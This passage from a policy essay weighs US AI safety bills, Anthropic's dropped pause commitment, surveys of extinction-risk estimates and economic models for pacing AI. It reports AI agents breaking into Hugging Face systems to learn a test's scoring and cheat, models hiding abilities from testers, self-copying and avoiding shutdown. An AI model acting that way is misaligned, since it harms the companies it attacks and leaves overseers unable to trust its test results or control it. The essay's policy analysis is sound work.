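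| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

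A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. This protects start-ups, but it also means that a company with no revenue could spend $20 billion without ever needing a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. When Ilya Sutskever and others founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

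The bill would require developers to report more kinds of incidents than California's law does. They would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, for example if the model copied itself onto outside servers.

Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. Verifiers would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce, who could revoke it. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

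But verifiers must apply a difficult standard. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is close to the cost-benefit calculation that legislators can't do for extinction, and the bill assigns it to a private organisation. A verifier would at least have some test results for biological weapons, but two honest and competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the risk of losing control of the same model.

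If a verifier does find that a model's safeguards fall short and that a catastrophic risk is imminent, this is what follows:

1. The verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary may issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
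3. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The secretary may then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Anyone who violates an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. The secretary could also act without a verifier's report.

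This is weaker than Karnofsky's chain in one important way, because the secretary does not have to act on any test result. The verifier must report the danger, but a secretary who thinks the fear of AI is a hoax could still leave the model running. Congress could fix this by making a short suspension automatic and requiring the secretary to give written reasons for lifting it.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. Under the changes that Representative Trahan proposed in November 2026, states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, and those laws might fill some of the gaps.

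### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The evaluators too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the department halt a model on its own authority, but under Anthropic's bill the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

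Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, would leave the government unable to stop a model that might kill only a few people. It also objects that the bill doesn't cover fraud. These complaints are reasonable for ordinary harms but hardly matter for extinction, which would far exceed the threshold.

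For extinction, the requirement that the danger be "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, and the FRONTIER Act has it too. A laboratory might find good evidence that its next model could defeat any attempt to shut it down, but that would not prove that the model was about to do so. In June, Anthropic asked for a broader power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. The company says its draft represents the June proposals.

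Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which contains those proposals, avoids the FRONTIER Act's gap for companies without sales. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

Requiring a judge's approval would take time, but it would protect companies from a hostile government. The Trump administration, for example, banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed after the June order that the government could now stop a model, but had not settled who should decide or what evidence should be enough. Both bills settle who decides, but neither sets a test result that would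 be enough to justify an order. The FRONTIER Act does require the secretary to apply any assessment methods the department has published, except when issuing a provisional order.

Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who has argued for federal regulation of auditors, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

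Anthropic had earlier made the best-known voluntary if-then commitment, promising in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The trigger worked on that occasion without preventing the model's release.

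Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's main reason was competition. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers might determine how fast the technology advanced, and the world could become less safe. It also said that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safely below a threshold, but they did not prove that the model had crossed it. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and it thought no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

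Competitive pressure is an argument for a binding trigger, because a law would stop a company's domestic rivals at the same time. Ambiguous tests are a more serious problem for this approach, because a commerce secretary or a judge would face the same unclear results. A law could only determine who bears the burden of proof. Requiring a developer to show that its model is below the threshold would produce more false alarms, while requiring the government to show that the model is above it would cause more warnings to be missed.

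This is only one company's experience, though in April 2025 OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception in case a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Companies seem to keep voluntary triggers when the safeguard is affordable and abandon them when keeping the promise could put them behind their competitors. Legislatures can also back down, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk uses six days before they were due to apply. But a legislature has to change the law in public, which takes longer than rewriting a company policy.

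### Whether disclosure replaces stronger rules

Some people who want a ban worry that legislators will pass a disclosure law, claim to have dealt with AI and move on. Companies might also accept disclosure to avoid stricter rules. According to Newsquawk, which relayed a Punchbowl report based on anonymous sources, senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a federal bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was over whether to rely on mandatory disclosure or give the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions.

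The president's veto makes a weak law more likely. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might win enough votes to override a veto, but that a broader law might have to be too mild to be especially useful.

So far, though, the disclosure laws have led to stronger proposals. Illinois took the duties in California's law and added outside audits. The FRONTIER Act has many of the same duties and adds verifiers and emergency orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that it was "time to go beyond transparency" (reported in Quartz, 2026). None of the stronger federal proposals has passed, so this is only modest evidence that disclosure is a first step toward stronger rules.

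A more concrete danger is that federal law could preempt stronger state rules. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If Congress combined that clause with weak federal duties, the country could get less evidence than the states already require.

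### Whether the trigger would come too late

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about July to write rules for licensing verifiers. Companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, so assessments might not begin until mid-2028. In September 2026 Amodei said he feared that a group of AI agents could take control of "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months, CNA reported. If he is right, the assessments would begin too late. The secretary could use emergency powers sooner, but would have much less information to guide their use.

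Even after that, a model could change a lot between reports. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in six months (2<sup>6/4</sup> ≈ 2.8). The bill partly deals with this by giving a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but this works only if the verifier notices the change.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The under secretary could then have ordered a special assessment. It is much less clear that the commerce secretary could have suspended the model. Nobody died, and the secretary would have needed to argue that agents able to break into one company posed an imminent danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

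A more sensitive trigger would be any escape from a test environment. The developer would have to stop using the model until an outside evaluator had found the cause. This rule would have applied in July without anyone having to estimate how close the world was to a catastrophe. It would also halt work after harmless accidents, so legislators might limit the halt to a few weeks unless the evaluator found something serious.

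### Who holds the evidence and who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator depends on what the developer lets it see. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and they must state in their reports if a developer limited that access. The annual auditors are in a weaker position because a developer could stop them from taking notes or copying documents. Employees are another source of evidence. The July text lets anyone report an incident confidentially, but it has no section protecting whistleblowers, as Anthropic's draft does.

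Both bills would also let a developer pay the people who assess it. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act forbids them for annual auditors and leaves the details for verifiers to be set by regulation. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again next year.

An experiment in India suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system. Auditors in the new system were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution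 standard, and their factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much was due to payment alone.

The FRONTIER Act includes something like the rechecks, since the under secretary can order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier that approved inadequate safeguards could lose its licence, but only after someone discovered the mistake, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Congress could copy more of the Gujarat system by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of registration.

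## Can the probability of extinction be measured well enough to guide law?

Even an evaluator with full access to a company and no financial interest in the result would struggle to turn its findings into a probability that everyone dies. People mainly estimate probabilities by counting how often something has happened, modelling what would cause it, or asking experts. When something has never happened, counting and modelling provide so little evidence that legislators have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

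### Why counting and modelling don't get far

AI has not caused human extinction so far, but that is very weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 50% a year, people would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of surviving the four years since ChatGPT's release. And because only survivors can check the record, they will find no human extinction in it however large the risk is. Counting other kinds of cases doesn't help much, because the estimate depends on which cases are chosen. Earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone, suggest a tiny risk, while Tokson's comparison with the species that humans wiped out suggests a much larger one.

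Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they have measured. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried something similar for AI. He split the danger into six steps, from people becoming able to build highly capable AI systems by 2070 to a permanent loss of human power that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

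0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave each step a probability a quarter lower than his original figure would get less than 1%. A model like this helps two people see where they disagree, but Carlsmith had no failure rates to put into it and relied on his own judgement.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that civilisation could collapse without humanity dying out, so a model of literal extinction needs another step.

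### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

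The organisers asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, as the political writer Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Since the question combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive, the answers don't show how much of the 10% is for extinction.

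Small changes in wording can make a large difference in this survey. The researchers gave a median date of 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Their answers about extinction are more stable, but not fully consistent. In 2023 the organisers randomly gave respondents different versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% for the same outcome from human inability to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen.

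Critics also often point to the low response rate. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the survey. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone asked could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't respond would have put the risk that high, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

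Katja Grace, who runs the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that the organisers pay people to take part. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median estimate as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried activists didn't inflate the result, but it is less reassuring about how much expertise went into the answers.

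Survey results can depend heavily on how people came to be in the sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question among the audience of a public event at Harvard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10.0% across 241 language models. The models had probably learned the figure from published polls of experts, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

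Estimates from current and former AI company staff are often higher, but they cover different time frames and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects all three estimates.

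Experts agree somewhat more about catastrophes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an event could qualify through financial losses alone.

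### Experts and superforecasters

Expertise in AI may not make researchers good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, therefore ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that included 89 experts on global dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast alone and in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

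Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would converge, but on most risks they didn't. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, individual forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance, and specialists a 21.4% chance, to the score AI reached on a test of mathematics problems, according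 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk a little less, although people can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to work together to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that neither group had moved much. They disagreed mainly about AI's long-term future and about which side should have to prove its case.

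The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected even one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

The gap would be hard to close even if both groups agreed on what new evidence meant. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% chance is about 1 to 830. If a discovery tripled everyone's odds, the worried group would go from 20% to 43%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.36%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptics would need about eight separate findings that each doubled their odds.

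The institute has since asked for forecasts that depend on how fast AI develops. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

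| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster on this scale would kill over 800 million people and could still leave more than seven billion alive, so extinction should be less likely than such a disaster. The table is more useful to a legislator than a single number because it links the risk to the pace of AI development, which legislators can watch. These experts estimate that the risk for the century is about five times higher if AI follows the rapid scenario than if it follows the slow one.

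### Whether legislators should use the numbers

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, an argument that Tokson answers. They point out that there are no similar past events to count, and no theory that predicts the danger the way physics predicts an asteroid's path. Estimates therefore rest on opinion, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging very rare events.

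Forecasting tournaments commonly score people by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in 10,000 times exaggerates the danger a hundredfold, but whenever nothing happens her penalty is only 0.01², or 0.0001. She could keep an excellent record for decades. Until a disaster happened, so could a forecaster who understated the danger a hundredfold by always saying 0.0001%.

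Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk. Their moral objection to basing restrictions on controversial beliefs also applies to basing them on numbers that come from intuition.

Grace replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A legislature that lets companies build a technology quickly is betting that the danger is small, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. A legislator who rejects an effective rule as too costly is acting as if the risk is below the break-even probability.

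Grace is right that legislators can't avoid making a judgement, but this doesn't show that 10% is the right number. She says the survey's forecasts are rough and that people should investigate the danger instead of acting on the exact figures. The surveys are good evidence that more than a few people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which is enough to support rules that impose little burden. They are much too weak to settle whether a ban is worth a large sacrifice, because it could be worth it if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%.

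Researchers draw different conclusions from their estimates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years, 34% wanted it to develop faster and 29% preferred the current speed. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

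Some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI, as a reader commenting on Hanania's article observed. Their low estimates would then be a weak reason not to regulate, because they partly depend on regulation. A legislator deciding on a rule needs to know the risk with and without it, and most surveys collect neither estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. It recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies, and suggests treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do with wars they consider unlikely.

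### Writing disasters for insurers to price

People have to think of a disaster before they can assign it a probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *Dark Speculation* and propose that governments, companies or non-profits combine scenario writing with the methods insurers use.

The US Treasury already does something like this for terrorism. In one exercise it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. No such attack had ever happened. For AI, the process would work like this:

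1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it.
2. It sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. They estimate how likely the catastrophe is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have really happened.
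4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined disasters into a revised estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

As in car insurance, expected loss is frequency multiplied by the size of the loss. If the underwriters expect a disaster to happen once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion, it adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. Analysts who use only past records would count it as zero. Analysts who don't write scenarios systematically might still think of this one. If they had a 30% chance of doing so, they would on average miss 70% of its expected loss, or $350 million a year.

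People who write disaster scenarios for a living may come to overestimate the danger and alarm everyone else. Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if an exaggerated estimate is large enough to make a regulator delay or prohibit AI. This is more likely early on, when there are few other estimates to average it with. An error of $100 billion in one scenario shifts the average of five scenarios by $20 billion, but the average of fifty by only $2 billion.

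Their main safeguard is to keep the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can judge a vivid story to be almost impossible. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If the imagined loss grows tenfold, they must cut their estimate of its frequency at least tenfold to stop the expected loss from growing. That is the right response to an exaggerated story, but underwriters who routinely discounted the largest disasters would also dismiss a real risk of extinction.

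Carpenter and colleagues admit that the estimates can't be checked against reality unless a catastrophe happens. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, which wouldn't happen if the underwriters shared a bias. It also assumes that the expected loss is finite, but Weitzman argued that analysts may not be able to assume this for extreme losses. The process can't include disasters that nobody has imagined.

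The method therefore seems best suited to limited disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, where underwriters can draw on experience with blackouts and cyberattacks. For extinction, the stories may be more useful than the prices. For example, a story about an engineered disease could show that a laboratory supplier had a chance to stop the attacker. The method is still only a proposal, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

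### What the incidents of 2026 measure

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. The best documented is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to review. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site Smartmania, reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored so that they could cheat.

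The July incident is evidence about all three conditions for loss of control: capability, tendency and access. The agents could work together to break into another company's systems. They tended to pursue a good score by means nobody had authorised. They had access because OpenAI had failed to isolate them, so the incident is evidence about the company's safety practices as much as about its models.

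The reviews don't provide a rate for extinction. Estimating one from incidents like this would require knowing how often serious escapes happen and how likely each one is to end in extinction. With three escapes a year, the annual risk would be about 0.3% if 1 in 1,000 ended in extinction, but 0.0003% if 1 in a million did. Aviation investigators can learn a lot from near misses because they also have records of crashes, but no AI escape has ended in extinction.

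Even the number of escapes is uncertain, because outsiders know only about those that a developer or victim noticed and disclosed. A rise in reported escapes could mean that agents are getting more dangerous, companies are running more of them, or people are looking harder. To calculate a rate, investigators would also need to know how many agents companies ran without incident.

People can reasonably interpret the July incident in different ways. A sceptic can point out that nobody died and that the agents were trying to get a better score rather than power. Someone more worried can reply that hundreds of agents committed a serious intrusion for something so trivial. The incident should raise most people's estimate of how easily developers can lose control of their agents. How much it should raise their estimate of extinction risk depends on what they think would happen after an escape,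 which no one can determine from the reviews.

### What tests before release can miss

Testing models before release seems a safer way to learn than waiting for incidents, although the July intrusion began during a test. Developers and government institutes look for dangerous abilities, for example by trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Such tests are good at finding problems the testers have thought of, but Carpenter and colleagues note that testers can't foresee everything users will do with a model, or every way it might cause harm. A model might also hide some of its abilities from testers.

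Tests can miss rare failures even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it does something dangerous once in every million uses. Testers who run it 10,000 times have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If 700 million people then use it once a week, it will fail about 700 times a week. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *f*, testers need about 3/*f* runs without a failure, or three million runs for a rate of one in a million. Even then, they have to assume that test behaviour matches real use, which is doubtful now that models increasingly recognise tests.

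A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, the testers know it has that ability, but if it doesn't, it may lack the ability or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Tests also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that models have sometimes seen the questions during training.

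### What should change the estimate, and when

Some future observations should change a reasonable person's estimate even though none of them would produce an exact probability:

| Observation | Effect on the estimate | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Higher | At any time, unless the model hides the ability |
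| AI completes software projects that take people several weeks, or does more than half of AI research | Higher for the near future | Possibly 2027 for the software projects |
| Agents keep escaping after developers have fixed the causes of earlier escapes | Higher | Within a year or two, if developers report escapes |
| Escapes become rarer per million runs while agents become more capable | Lower | After several years of comparable records |
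| Developers correctly predict how new, more capable models will behave, and outsiders confirm it | Lower | After several generations of models |
| AI capabilities stop improving | Lower for the near future | After a few years, since a short pause would look the same |

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating the two signs in the second row as reasons to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. The date for the software projects comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can handle. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about nine months.

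A single test or escape can reveal that a model is dangerous, but showing that models are reliably safe takes a long record, and each new model may behave differently from the last. A legislature that holds off in the hope of reassurance may therefore wait for years.

A disaster that killed some people would attract more attention than any of these signs. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which implies only about a 16% chance of such a warning by then. Some forecasters expected a smaller disaster to make governments act before a much larger one, but this assumes that the smaller one comes first.

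Whether there is time to gather the evidence depends on how soon the danger might arrive. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Several years of incident records would come too late if he is right, but there is probably time to collect them if the median expert's slow scenario is right, with a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

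## Does waiting teach regulators more than it costs?

Collecting several years of incident records helps only if legislators can safely wait that long. Waiting can mean putting off a law while companies keep building, or passing a law that makes the companies wait. Economists have modeled both, and they disagree mostly about how people find out whether a technology is dangerous.

### Two things that may be hard to undo

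Supporters of a ban rely on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wild land. A company that leaves an ancient forest standing can still clear it next year, but once the forest is cleared nobody can put it back, even if people later realise how much they valued it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less land than the average costs and benefits would justify, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

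This can be an argument for restricting AI early. But a law can also be hard to undo, like the 1986 rule on old emails, and nobody can undo the deaths of patients who were waiting for a cure.

A simple example shows the trade-off between the two kinds of irreversibility. Suppose a legislature must decide whether to allow a new technology this year. Allowing it brings $10 billion of benefits immediately. There is an 80% chance that the technology is safe, and everyone finds out at the end of the year whether it is. If it is safe, it brings another $50 billion later. If it is harmful and already in use, it does $100 billion of permanent damage.

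Legislators who had to make a permanent decision now would allow it, because its expected value is 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100), or $30 billion, compared with zero for a ban. They would do better, though, to restrict it for a year and then decide. They would lose the first $10 billion but avoid the damage, so the expected value would rise to 0.8 × 50, or $40 billion.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that they fail to repeal the restriction even after the technology proves safe. Restricting it is then worth only $20 billion, and they should allow it. If the damage would be $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the answer flips back:

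| What legislators can't undo | Allow now | Restrict for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| $100 billion of damage | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| $100 billion of damage, and half the time the rule | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| $200 billion of damage, and half the time the rule | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Whether option value favours waiting or early restriction therefore depends on which mistake is harder to correct. A sunset clause makes early restriction more attractive because it makes the rule easier to undo.

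Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently later. This approach is sensible but limited, because it preserves the option to pass a law later without preserving the option to reverse what a company has done in the meantime.

### Learning from time and learning from use

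In the example, everyone learns the truth after a year whether or not anyone uses the technology. The result depends on this assumption. If people could learn only from use, they would learn nothing from a year's restriction. They would face the same gamble a year later, with an expected value of (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100), or $20 billion, compared with $30 billion if they had allowed the technology at once.

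In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society gradually learns how risky a technology is, at a speed that doesn't depend on what regulators or companies do. In their model, a disaster does more damage if many industries already use the technology, because some of them can't switch back. They find that adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

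In a 2025 paper, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumed instead that people discover AI's harms by using it. In his model, this generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using AI when it turns out to be harmful.

Gans's argument works best when harm is proportional to use. If the legislature in the example allowed a trial at a tenth of full scale, it would expect 1 + 40 − 2, or $39 billion, almost as much as if it could learn the same thing without a trial. Banks and hospitals can test software this way. But a trial of superintelligence might be more than a tenth as dangerous as a full release, since one escaped copy could be enough to cause the full harm.

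Researchers would learn little about AI's risks just by waiting. They can learn a good deal by studying a model that the public never uses, but some problems appear only when many people or agents use a system at once.

A long run without accidents can also mislead people. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately as it develops the technology and cares less than society about the harm. If disasters are rare and extreme, each month without one makes the developer a little more optimistic, and it may stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development doesn't reliably prevent this. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a fixed charge at the start, then freedom to develop up to a hard limit. The regulator can raise the limit only in response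 to what it has learned itself.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a company that learns both by scaling up its technology, which it can't reverse, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator may know less than the company, and the company may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from failure.

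They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period but always lets it go slower. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the company itself, using only what it knows. If a test goes badly, the regulator can cut the next increase to zero, and if the evidence is reassuring, it can allow a larger one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen itself. If the company knows more, it can depart from that path only by going slower. Since the company is keener on the technology than society is, any news bad enough to make the company slow down would make society want to slow down too. The company's private knowledge can therefore improve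 the outcome but not worsen it.

The speed limit also solves a commitment problem. A regulator may announce a rule and later prefer to change it, and a company that expects this can adjust its behaviour to get a better deal. Under the paper's assumptions, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon.

The result is elegant, but it doesn't tell a legislator what pace is safe. Its worst case covers only what the company knows and wants, whereas maximin considers the worst possible outcome. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful. One who puts it at 0.1% would set a much higher limit than one who puts it at 20%, and the proof would apply equally to both. The model also assumes that a harmful technology causes losses that grow with its scale, so society survives to react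 to bad news. That assumption fails if scaling up by one more step could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Four ways to pace AI companies

On 5 August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop, proposed some more concrete limits. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on slowing AI development deliberately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives four options:

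- **Pause.** Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
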